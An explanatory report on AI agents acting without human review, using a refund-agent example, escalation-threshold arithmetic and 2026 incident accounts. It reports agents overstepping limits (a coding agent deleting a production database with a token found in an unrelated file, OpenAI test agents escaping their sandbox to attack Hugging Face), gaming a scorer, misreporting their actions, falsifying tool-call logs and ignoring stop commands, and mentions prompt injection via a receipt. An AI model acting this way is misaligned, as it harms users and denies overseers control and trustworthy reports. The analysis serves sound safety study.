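# Autonomous agents that act without review: skipped escalations, decision errors and what adversarial testing shows

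## What is an escalation, and in what ways can an agent skip one?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, which are functions that read or change things outside the model, such as looking up a database record, sending an email or making a payment. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle routine paperwork. Some tool calls are hard to undo, so an agent that has worked out what to do still has to decide whether to do it without asking. An agent escalates when it asks a person, or a higher authority in the system, to make that decision instead of acting on its own. It skips an escalation when it acts even though the decision should have gone to someone else.

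### One claim, step by step

For example, an online shop might use an agent to settle 1,000 refund claims a day. The agent can pay a claim, refuse it or hand it to a human reviewer. A customer writes that a $140 coffee machine arrived with a cracked tank, and attaches a photo.

The model only produces text. The software around it, called a harness, passes it tool results, runs its tool calls and enforces limits. The harness supplies the customer's message, the shop's instructions and a list of tools. The model outputs a call to look up the order, and the harness runs it and adds the result to the model's input. The next call retrieves the refund policy, under which claims within 30 days qualify but an account with three refunds in the past 90 days needs a supervisor's decision. Another call retrieves the account history. The model then outputs a call that amounts to "pay $140 to this card",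 and the payment goes through unless the harness holds calls of that kind. Engineers call this cycle of reasoning, calling a tool and reading the result a ReAct loop. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) built its test agents on this loop and let it run until the agent finished or hit a resource limit.

That sequence had no separate step for deciding whether to ask someone. DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate*, argue that an agent makes this decision anyway. Each time the agent calls a tool, sends a reply or saves a change, it has in effect chosen not to ask for help first. The choice is trivial for the order lookup but not for the payment, and in both cases the log records the action but not the choice to go ahead without asking. To find a skipped escalation in the log, a reviewer needs a standard for which claims the agent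 should have handed over. The shop has one such rule (three refunds in 90 days), but many doubtful claims will fall under no rule.

An agent also chooses whether to escalate when it refuses a request or simply answers a question. *In the GenAI Era, Why Are Customer Service Chatbots Dumb?*, published by PYMNTS, recounts how Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy, but a tribunal in British Columbia held it responsible in 2024. The chatbot moved no money, but its answer was an unreviewed output, meaning an answer or action that takes effect before anyone able to reject it has examined it.

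Many deployments use an agent pipeline, in which one part's output is the next part's input. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, draw such a system as a graph of agents, tools, data sources and human checkpoints, where the run pauses for permission or clarification. In the shop, one agent might sort the mail and another judge the photos before the refund agent decides. An escalation can then be skipped at more points. If the photo agent's assessment of the crack was uncertain but it wrote "damage confirmed", the refund agent's input contains no sign of that uncertainty to prompt an escalation.

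*SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into small checking programs, defines escalation fairly strictly for customer service. A reply counts if it transfers the customer to a live person, opens a ticket that a human specialist will handle, says that a person will get in touch, or links to an immediate live chat. Giving out a phone number or a general support page does not count. *SCOPE* separately checks whether the conversation warranted an escalation. The agent passes only when the two results match, so it can fail either by skipping a warranted escalation or by making an unwarranted one.

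### Four ways for an escalation to fail

Sometimes an agent skips an escalation because it has no way to make one. Suppose a refund claim for a coffee machine comes from an account with four recent refunds. The policy requires a supervisor to decide the claim, but none of the agent's tools can reach one, so the agent can only pay the claim, refuse it or stall.

Baek and colleagues, who ran a joint test for the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea, print a transcript of a nearly identical case. Their refund agent had an email tool and an instruction to email its supervisor about risky customers, but no address, so it asked the customer for one. The customer replied that she had no supervisor. The agent apologised, promised that a supervisor would contact her within one business day, and then asked her for the address again. Later it pasted the customer's confidential risk flags into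 its message to her and reported that it had not revealed them. The printed exchange contains no email to a supervisor. This is a single transcript chosen to illustrate a point, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate. It does show a weakness in judging escalations by what the agent says, because the promise of contact would satisfy the definition in *SCOPE* even though no supervisor had heard of the case.

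An agent with no route to a person need not take a bad action, because the harness can stop the run. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode in which a second model screens risky commands in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that after three blocked commands in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness halts the agent and turns to a person. If the program has no interface for asking one, the harness ends the process. The refund agent's equivalent is to leave the claim unpaid, which protects the shop's money but leaves the customer without a resolution. In *‘AI won’*, the Hindustan Times relays one customer's complaint, which the newspaper did not verify, of spending twenty minutes with a refund chatbot over ₹820 with no way to reach a human. CBS News reports in *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* that the consumer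 agent Fo, which pursues refunds for buyers, has staff on call to finish jobs it cannot, according to the company behind it.

In other cases the agent can escalate but doesn't. The shop's agent has a hand-over tool and reads the three-refund rule, but it finds the photo convincing and pays the refund. This kind of failure is the most directly attributable to the model. Anthropic describes a coding agent that hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials when it could have asked for permission.

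An agent may also escalate correctly but get an approval without a proper review. Suppose it sends the claim to a reviewer with the note "eligible, recommend payment". The reviewer sees an approval prompt, a request that a person allow one specific action before it runs, and clicks yes without opening the account history. One reason this happens is approval fatigue, the decline in attention of a person who must answer many such prompts. The log then shows a human approval that looks like any other. An approval can also be recorded without any human review. Luo and Leon-Garcia had a script approve every human checkpoint in their prototype so that 150 test runs could finish unattended, and they recorded this in the audit trail. The checkpoints still worked as designed, pausing the runs until approvals arrived.

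An escalation can also go unanswered. The agent might hand over the coffee-machine claim on Friday evening, after the last reviewer has gone home. A checkpoint of the kind that Luo and Leon-Garcia describe pauses the run and resumes it according to the human decision, so somebody has to settle in advance what the harness does if no decision comes. It could wait indefinitely, refuse the claim after two days, or pay it after two days, perhaps to keep the shop's promises about speed. If it pays, the escalation has only delayed an unreviewed payment.

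### Handing over too much

An agent that escalated all 1,000 claims would never make an unreviewed payment, but, as DiSorbo and Ju point out, it would also save none of the human work it was supposed to replace. The escalation threshold is the probability of being right below which the agent hands a decision to a reviewer. Where to set it depends on the cost of a mistake compared with the cost of a reviewer's time.

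*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) treats unnecessary escalation as a separate error. An agent makes this error when it transfers a conversation it could have completed or refused itself, or when it repeats the transfer until the customer is stuck. In the retail example, a customer wants a price difference refunded as a gift card instead of through PayPal. The agent explains that it has already submitted the exchange, that an order allows only one, and that the refund method can no longer change. Although this already resolves the request, the agent then transfers the customer to a human, who would have to read the conversation and refuse again.

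A case that an agent hands over can take longer than one that a person handles from the start. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed an August 2024 field experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's main marketplace, where workers supervised an agent that handled standardised customer chats. When a question exceeded the agent's abilities and software passed the chat to the worker, the chat lasted 19.1% longer than a comparable one that a person handled throughout. Ratings and repeat contacts did not differ measurably between the two groups. Chats that the agent finished alone were 64.6% shorter, and the longer handed-over chats offset some of that time saving. Customers rated the agent-only chats 0.858 points lower on a five-point scale.

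In the refund shop, escalating too many claims also produces two of the failures above. If a careful review takes six minutes, one reviewer can handle 80 claims in an eight-hour day. If the agent escalates 50, the reviewer can check them all carefully. If it escalates 400, the reviewer can either spend 72 seconds on each and risk approving some unread, or review 80 carefully and leave 320 unanswered that evening.

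### Before, during and after the action

A check can prevent a payment only if it happens before the payment is made. The payment is then held until a person or program has ruled on it. Luo and Leon-Garcia's design, for example, can allow an action, block it, escalate it to a human or "sanitize" it, which here could mean reducing a $1,400 refund to the $140 that the customer paid.

A supervisor who monitors an agent while it works can change the rest of the run but cannot recall a payment that has already gone out. Alibaba's workers watched chats through a dedicated interface, and because each person could watch only a limited number, an algorithm flagged chats at risk of failing. Wang and colleagues report that, of the 11,069 chats the agent handled, the algorithm escalated 44.1% for technical reasons and 8.6% because the customer was frustrated or doubtful. Workers took over another 12.3%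 unprompted, and the remaining 35.0% had no escalation.

Late interventions had worse results. Chats that the algorithm escalated over frustration tended to reach a worker near the end. They ran 40.8% longer than comparable human-only chats, and their ratings were 0.928 points lower. Workers also put less effort into these chats after taking over. Selection probably explains part of the gap, since the comparison chats were similar in customer, worker and issue but had not necessarily gone wrong already.

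Inspecting the log after an agent has finished can help people find errors and sometimes reverse them, which may be enough for reversible actions. For example, Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without a check because version control keeps the old copies. A refund sent to a stranger's card is much harder to recover.

Two rates describe how good a check is, whoever or whatever performs it. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the check lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops. Suppose the agent proposes 800 payments in a day and 40 of them are wrong. A check that stops 30 of the 40 has a miss rate of 25%. If it also stops 38 of the 760 correct payments, its false-alarm rate is 5%, and more than half of the 68 payments sent to the reviewer are correct.

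### Where a bad action comes from

An honest mistake is an error about the facts. The refund agent finds two customers with the same name and pays the wrong one. In Anthropic's example for programmers, an agent mistakes a shared resource for a test copy. Baek and colleagues caught a flight-booking agent announcing a "payment completed" message that had never appeared in its tool output, then entering both flights in a calendar as confirmed. Such mistakes are hard to escalate because an agent that believes it has seen the confirmation has no doubts to report.

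An agent may also have all its facts right and still do more than the user authorised. For example, it pays for the coffee machine and then, to be helpful, refunds two earlier orders that the customer had grumbled about. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour and gives the example of a user who asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a code project. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local ones. Anthropic finds such actions tricky to catch because they look like reasonable problem-solving but go beyond what the user approved.

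The last source is manipulation by an outsider. The best-known form is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads to divert it from its user's task. For example, someone could add small print to a receipt telling the agent to approve the claim without consulting the supervisor. Cruder methods may work too. In one test conversation in *CUEing User Simulators*, a faulty simulated customer changed identity halfway through, and the agent accepted the new name and disclosed that person's order. The change was accidental, but a thief could do the same on purpose.

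Deliberate deception can be hard to tell from an honest mistake, since customers also mislead agents in good faith. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated customers a plausible but wrong idea of what would solve their problem, and told them to accept correction if the agent pushed back. On a customer-service benchmark covering airlines, retail and telecoms, five models scored 11.2% to 37.2% lower than on the same tasks without the wrong idea.

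Anthropic lists one more possibility, a misaligned model that pursues its own goal, but wrote in the same post that it was not seeing this in practice, though this is a developer's account of its own models. Agents can also fail at routine work. Baek and colleagues tested three models on twelve tasks that involved no attacker. The models met every criterion for correctness and safe data handling in only 15.0% to 58.3% of runs, depending on the model, the set of tasks and which institute ran the test.

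Adversarial testing, also called red teaming, means deliberately searching for inputs or situations in which a system fails. Testers of the refund agent might hide instructions in a receipt, pose as another customer or leave the review queue unstaffed, then check whether the agent pays a claim it should have refused or handed over for review.

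## How does an unchecked decision by an agent become harm?

An agent's bad decision causes damage only when it is carried out, usually by the harness running a tool call but sometimes by a person following the agent's advice. The damage depends on what the agent or person has permission to change and whether anyone can undo the change. In 2026, a small software company called PocketOS lost its live database to a coding agent, Meta exposed internal data after an employee followed an agent's advice, and agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. In each case, it is possible to identify where checks were missing, where they were ignored, and where they came too late.

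### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the coding agent Cursor was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers use them. Cursor was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Partway through the job, it hit a credential mismatch, meaning its login details were not the ones the system expected.

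According to a blog post on Bubbles, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It searched for a token, a string of characters that identifies a program to a service much as a password identifies a person, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting live data. Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, so the agent's single command deleted both the database and its backups. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the deletion took nine seconds.

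The agent did not escalate when it hit the login problem, which was the obvious time to do so. According to SecurityBuzz's *When Agents Decide to "Fix" It*, the agent's instructions prohibited destructive, irreversible actions without the user's authorisation, but they were only text in the model's input, and no software enforced that rule. Railway's interface required no confirmation and did not limit the token to the staging environment. Once the agent had sent the command, a person watching the screen could have done nothing.

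The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. PocketOS eventually recovered its data, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) says Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion of Crane's post, though the article expected a full reconstruction to take weeks.

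Most of this account comes from Crane, an aggrieved customer of both Cursor and Railway. Some of it comes from the agent, which produced what Crane called a written confession when he asked it to explain itself. The Verge advises caution about the details for that reason. When a model is asked to explain an earlier action, it generates a plausible explanation that may not match what led to the action. SecurityBuzz takes the confession as evidence that the agent knew the rules and broke them, but such a text can't establish that.

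Cooper, on the suppliers' side, helped with the recovery, which supports Crane's claim that the data was gone. His help doesn't settle why the agent acted or how Cursor, Anthropic and Railway should share the blame. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task, but its text is AI-generated and adds no independent evidence.

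### Wrong advice at Meta

An agent can also cause harm without touching the system that fails. In March 2026, an engineer at Meta posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an internal AI agent to analyse it. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which draws on reporting by The Information, the agent then responded without permission. An employee acted on its incorrect advice, which exposed large amounts of company data to engineers who were not authorised to see it.

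The exposure lasted almost two hours according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), and over two hours according to ITPro. Meta gave it its second-highest internal severity rating. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled". This describes what employees did with the data and does not rule out that they had access to it.

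The colleague who ran the agent couldn't stop the response before it went out. The employee who followed it could have rejected it, but people read a forum reply as help and don't necessarily examine it the way a reviewer would examine a proposed change to the company's access controls. A filter that screens an agent's commands would probably have let the response through too, because the agent only wrote an answer. An agent's possible effects therefore include whatever its readers have permission to do, which a list of its tools doesn't show.

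### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these were probably impossible.

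Many of the agents kept trying. They began leaving messages for one another on an internal server meant for installing software, found a way from there to the internet, and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks agents discussed in these messages were among the 198 unsolved ones.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. Those 1,200 sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research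 model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The agents' motives are less certain than their number. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR used AI agents to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. By these labels, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully, and it found the two motives hard to separate. On either account, the agents' goal was to pass a test rather than to harm Hugging Face.

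The agents also had enough information to know they should stop. METR found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, and another called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. In the terms used for the refund agent, the attack was overreach, not an honest mistake.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before and after the breach. The dates below come from its own report, except for Hugging Face's lockout of the agents, which METR describes.

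| Date (2026) | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The activity continued into June |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Another alert followed the failure of the software server, and responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
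| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems | Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the breach | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert pointed to unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI connected its agents with the breach on 20 July and stopped the tests |

On 27 June the tool detected the activity and responders discovered that agents were using the server as a message board, but the staff on duty let the run continue. Part of the reason may be that an alert about hacking is easy to discount when it comes from a hacking test. The response on 5 July was much stronger but dealt mainly with the weaknesses in the server, and by 8 July agents had found another way out.

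OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the message board's significance at the time, although one team had noticed it in May and responders had described it in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI puts it more mildly, saying that with hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

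The breach began on 11 July, and OpenAI took nine days to recognise that its own agents were involved. By then Hugging Face had already ended the attack and announced it. OpenAI claims that its new monitoring software, which reads agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. METR did not assess that claim because OpenAI's safeguards were outside the agreed scope of its investigation. An earlier alert would have helped only if the response had been better than the one on 27 June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered an alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on software to end a test if nobody responds.

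OpenAI set the dates that METR investigated and could redact non-public information, though METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Because most transcripts were extremely long, METR's investigators had agents do much of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators caught some of the agents' errors and expect that others remain. The counts of messages and participants are therefore more reliable than the descriptions of motive.

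### Speed, permissions and the chance to undo

In the PocketOS case, once the agent had sent its command, the damage happened too quickly for anyone to stop it. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went from running code on a single machine to administrative control over several groups of machines in under 13 hours, starting on a Saturday. A team that reviewed its logs every Monday would have discovered this only after the damage was done.

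A supervisor who notices an error in time may still have no working way to stop the agent. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a researcher at Meta who gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she agreed. The agent's memory system dropped that condition, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. She sent stop commands from her phone, but it continued until she shut the program down by hand.

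OpenAI's failure to prevent the breach had much less to do with speed. Two weeks passed between the 27 June alert and the first intrusion at Hugging Face, which was ample time to stop the tests.

Whether a mistake can be reversed depends on the surrounding system as well as the action. The same delete command would have caused PocketOS only a short interruption if Railway had kept recent backups elsewhere. The kind of harm also matters. Meta could close off the exposed data within hours, but it could not reverse the disclosure to any employee who had already read it. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials but could not recall the private files that agents had already copied.

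A bad decision can do far less harm when the agent's permissions are no wider than its task requires. If PocketOS's token had worked only for web domains, Railway would have rejected the agent's delete command. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access from the test environment, but agents could reach a shared server that had a path to the outside. The possible harm depended on everything the agents could reach through other systems, including those OpenAI had not meant them to use in that way.

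An agent can also have access that no one chose to give it. Cursor found its token in an unrelated file, and OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the public internet. Anthropic gives a similar example of a coding agent that searched for other credentials after a login error. A company that reviews only the permissions it has assigned to an agent will miss any passwords and tokens that the agent can find.

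### When later steps treat an error as fact

A guess that an agent makes at step 4 can look the same at step 10 as a fact from a database. Agents also make mistakes when they use tools. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "tool hallucination", in which a model invents a tool, calls a real one with the wrong details, or misreports what it returned. These errors then spread through the rest of a plan. For instance, a wrong order number early in a refund claim will spoil the policy check and the payment even if the agent makes no further mistakes.

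The Hugging Face attack grew partly out of such an error. Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any of their tasks. They did not simply submit these answers, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would inspect their transcripts and disqualify anyone who got an answer the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up that inspection, so the agents could have cheated successfully straight away.

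The mistaken belief spread because each new agent received it as established knowledge. When an agent joined with the same task as the founder of the message board, the founder shared its research notes and told the newcomer that the scorer was strict about how an agent obtained its answer. The newcomer then coordinated hundreds of others in projects to deceive this imagined inspector, and the attack on Hugging Face began as a search for clues about how the scorer worked.

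Some false beliefs did not last. One agent announced, on very little evidence, that the containers running the agents would reset at a certain time, and others quickly showed that it was wrong. Everyone could check that prediction once the time had passed. The belief about the scorer was much harder to test because OpenAI shut each agent down after it submitted an answer.

### The arithmetic of a long chain

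Small error rates add up over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that all *n* steps succeed is *pⁿ*. With 20 steps at 95% reliability, the whole run succeeds about 36% of the time. For the run to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.74% of the time.

Real steps are seldom independent, and this changes both how often runs fail and how badly. If the refund agent settles 1,000 claims a day in 20 steps each and gets 5% of the steps wrong, it makes 1,000 wrong steps a day. If those errors fall at random, about 640 claims contain at least one, and most of those contain only one or two. But the errors could all have a single cause, such as a misread policy that spoils every step of the claims it affects. Then only 50 claims go wrong, but every step in them is wrong. The reliability per step is 95% in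 both cases, so the shop can't tell from that figure alone which situation it is in.

Agents can also recover from errors, as when a programmer's agent runs a test, sees it fail and repairs the code. If the refund agent caught and corrected three in five of its errors before moving on, its effective reliability would rise to 98% per step, and about 67% of runs would contain no lasting error. To recover, an agent needs a signal that something is wrong and a chance to act on it before the harm is done. Cursor had no such signal or chance between its delete command and the loss of the database.

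The assumption of independence is most misleading when a company relies on one agent to check another. A checker that misses 10% of errors would cut a 5% error rate per step to 0.5%, and about 90% of 20-step runs would have no errors. But that miss rate might come from a test on ordinary errors. If the checker runs on the same model as the agent and tends to miss the same errors, it might miss 60% of the agent's actual errors. Then 3% of steps would still be wrong, and only about 54% of runs would have no errors.

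These percentages don't measure the probability of harm, which also depends on the consequences of each error. A failed order lookup may waste a few seconds, while a single wrong deletion can shut down a company. An agent that is right 99% of the time can still be dangerous if its errors are concentrated in irreversible steps.

### When agents check and approve one another

The decisions of similar agents can depend strongly on one another, as they did among OpenAI's agents. METR identified 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began. Over 90% of them soon joined the attack, some perhaps only briefly. The group might have worked as a check on itself if agents had judged the plan separately and often objected, but most followed the same messages and took the same action.

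Mitchell and colleagues describe a basic failure between cooperating agents, in which one agent does not pass on information that another needs or does not ask for information it lacks. They also argue that when separate agents plan, carry out and evaluate the work, their exchanges can obscure something critical before a person sees any output. They draw on other people's studies. METR's investigation is newer and provides more direct evidence because it followed agents working together over several days, although on an aim that nobody had authorised.

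The agents invented approval procedures. They gave shared files an "owner", placed holds on risky actions and let one another veto plans. These rules worked fairly well in one case, when a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A second agent tested its own copy, announced a countdown and restored the file only after nobody had objected. The owner later thanked it.

In other cases, agents treated the absence of an objection as approval. One agent proposed a higher-stakes action, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. Another had obtained credentials for a cloud service and reasoned that it could see what they gave access to, because the message board showed no hold on using them.

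On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. The agents responded with cryptographic signatures, which let a reader verify that the same author wrote a series of messages. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. But METR found an agent that appeared to act on a signed message without verifying the signature.

An agent that asks another agent for permission has not necessarily escalated the decision. One agent considered emailing a researcher to request access to a dataset, worried that this would be manipulative, and asked the other agents on a message board to consent or veto. METR reports that ethical objections stopped the agents from pursuing this kind of approach. But the other agents had no more authority to decide than the one that asked, and only someone at OpenAI could have given a valid answer.

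OpenAI was running a persistent model under unusual conditions, without its normal safeguards and on tasks that were often impossible, and it had trained its models to work together in some settings. In its preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the harness and instructions that customers use. Although this result comes from the company itself, it is a good reason not to assume that agents in an ordinary refund pipeline would behave as these did.

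### When approved steps lead to an unapproved outcome

A series of decisions can cause harm even when a person has properly reviewed each one. Suppose a customer of the online shop asks to change the email address on an account, and a reviewer approves. The next day the agent asks a different reviewer to approve a new card for refunds, because the old one has expired. A week later a third reviewer approves a $140 refund for a cracked coffee machine, based on a photo and a purchase date within the 30-day limit. Each request looks ordinary, but together they send $140 to a thief who has taken over the account. The reviewers miss this because none of them sees all three requests.

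Limits on single actions leave a similar gap. If an agent can make any payment under $200 without approval, it can issue eight refunds of $140, a total of $1,120, without anyone reviewing them.

Huang attributes the gap to a mismatch between levels. People describe a task in ordinary language, the system allows or blocks single operations, and the harm appears in the overall result. A record could list 47 approvals without any indication of their combined effect. The more steps there are between a person's decision and the result, the less meaningful it is to say that the person authorised that result.

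The argument is convincing, but Huang's main example supports it only in part. An investor spent days building a product with a coding agent from Replit, and wrote key constraints in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives, then invented 4,000 user records and wrongly told him that he could not get his data back. Huang reads this as the result of many operations that each seemed plausible. Yet deleting the records was plainly harmful in itself, and an approval prompt at that step might have prevented it. In the PocketOS case, too, a single command did the damage.

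OpenAI's test environment better illustrates how acceptable parts can combine badly, although the parts here were permissions, not approved actions. OpenAI let agents use a shared server to install software, and it ran many agents at the same time. Each choice had an ordinary purpose, but together they gave agents that were supposed to work in isolation a place to leave messages. METR found that agents could post on the main board with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages.

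Huang points to proposals that would have the user approve the intended result before work begins and would base each permission on that result. One of them, from Google DeepMind, would limit agents to tasks whose outcomes software can verify. That might suit a program with a clear set of tests, but it would rule out much of the refund agent's work, because no formula can establish whether a photo shows a genuine crack. More modestly, the shop could show reviewers the recent changes to an account beside each refund request and count that account's refunds together instead of one at a time.

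### What METR's incident collection can and can't show

METR has also collected cases from several companies in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. As of June 2026, the collection held 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to hide this). Both appear in 25 incidents. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection.

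None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case. The Hugging Face incident in July suggests that monitoring may not remain this reliable. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR reviewed from that incident, agents had falsified the record of some of their tool calls. The examples METR saw were small tests and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

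Of the 44 incidents, METR found 18 in its own tests of models' abilities. It took another 24 from public documents, 21 of them from reports that Anthropic had published about its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies supplied the remaining two anonymously. Anthropic's large share reflects how much it publishes more than how its models compare with those of other developers.

METR's tests produced more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, but it included only those that stood out as interesting in a quick review. It left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The collection covers only deliberate overreach, so an incident like the one at Meta would not qualify if the agent just got the technical facts wrong. The public descriptions are often short, which makes the severity scores less certain. METR also cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies did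 not notice or report.

Calculating an incident rate would require a denominator, such as the number of tasks that agents attempted in the same period or the number of opportunities they had to overreach. METR has no such count. The 44 incidents would be a rate of 44 per million if companies ran a million comparable tasks, and a thousand times lower if they ran a billion. Even these rates would be minimums, because they would include only incidents that someone had noticed, described in enough detail and made available to METR.

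## When should an agent hand a decision to a person?

An agent should hand over a decision when acting alone would cost more, on average, than having a person review it. To compare the two, the agent needs the cost of a review, the cost of a mistake and the probability that its decision is right. A company can estimate both costs in advance, but the probability changes with every case.

### The cost rule

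Suppose a customer of the online shop claims $20 for a broken milk jug. A review takes $5 of a supervisor's time, and a wrong payment loses the shop $20. Assume for now that the supervisor is always right. Let *c_l* be the cost of the review, *c_w* the cost of a wrong action and *p* the probability that the agent is right. Acting alone costs (1 − *p*) × *c_w* on average, and escalating costs *c_l* whatever the agent believes. The agent should therefore escalate when *c_l* is smaller than (1 − *p*) × *c_w*, which is the same as

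*p* < 1 − *c_l*/*c_w*

DiSorbo and Ju prove that no other threshold gives a lower expected cost, provided the agent's estimate of *p* is accurate. For the milk jug, the threshold is 1 − 5/20, or 75%. If the agent is 70% likely to be right, paying the claim has an expected cost of 30% of $20, or $6. A review costs $5, so the agent should escalate. At 80%, the expected cost of paying falls to $4, so the agent should pay the claim. If the customer claims $140 for a coffee machine, the threshold rises to 96.4%. An agent that is 90% sure of both claims should therefore pay the one for the jug and escalate the one for the coffee machine.

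If the agent overestimates its chance of being right by 10 points, it puts the 70% claim at 80%, calculates an expected loss of $4 and pays. The true expected loss is still $6. The error effectively lowers the threshold from 75% to 65%, so the agent pays every claim between those two figures without review. At 65%, the expected loss is $7, while a review costs $5.

Underestimates waste money too. An agent that underestimates its chance of being right by 10 points still sends a claim to the supervisor when its true chance is just under 85%, so the shop spends $5 to avoid an expected loss of about $3. Whether the estimate is too high or too low, the extra cost per claim is at most *c_w* times the error, which here is $2 for the jug and $14 for the coffee machine.

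### The reject option and learning to defer

The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1957) applied decision theory to machines that recognise characters, and gave separate weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, in which the machine declines to name the character. In a 1970 paper, Chow worked out the best rule for rejecting and how the error rate falls as a machine rejects more. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, restate the rule for the case where a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a constant loss *c*. The machine should then answer only if its confidence is at least 1 − *c*. With *c* = 5/20, this gives the shop's 75% threshold.

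Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that the single threshold in Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are wrong. They proposed a separate threshold for each class and reported better results on remote-sensing images. Similarly, if the shop's agent is overconfident about photos of damage but judges late deliveries well, the shop could raise the threshold for photos alone.

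The reject option also gives every rejection the same penalty, as if whoever receives the case always did equally well. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped this assumption and called the result learning to defer. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is inaccurate on the unpigmented kind. If a doctor is even less accurate on those cases, the model should decide them itself despite its uncertainty. They prove that the reject option is the special case of learning to defer in which the person's expected loss is the same on every example.

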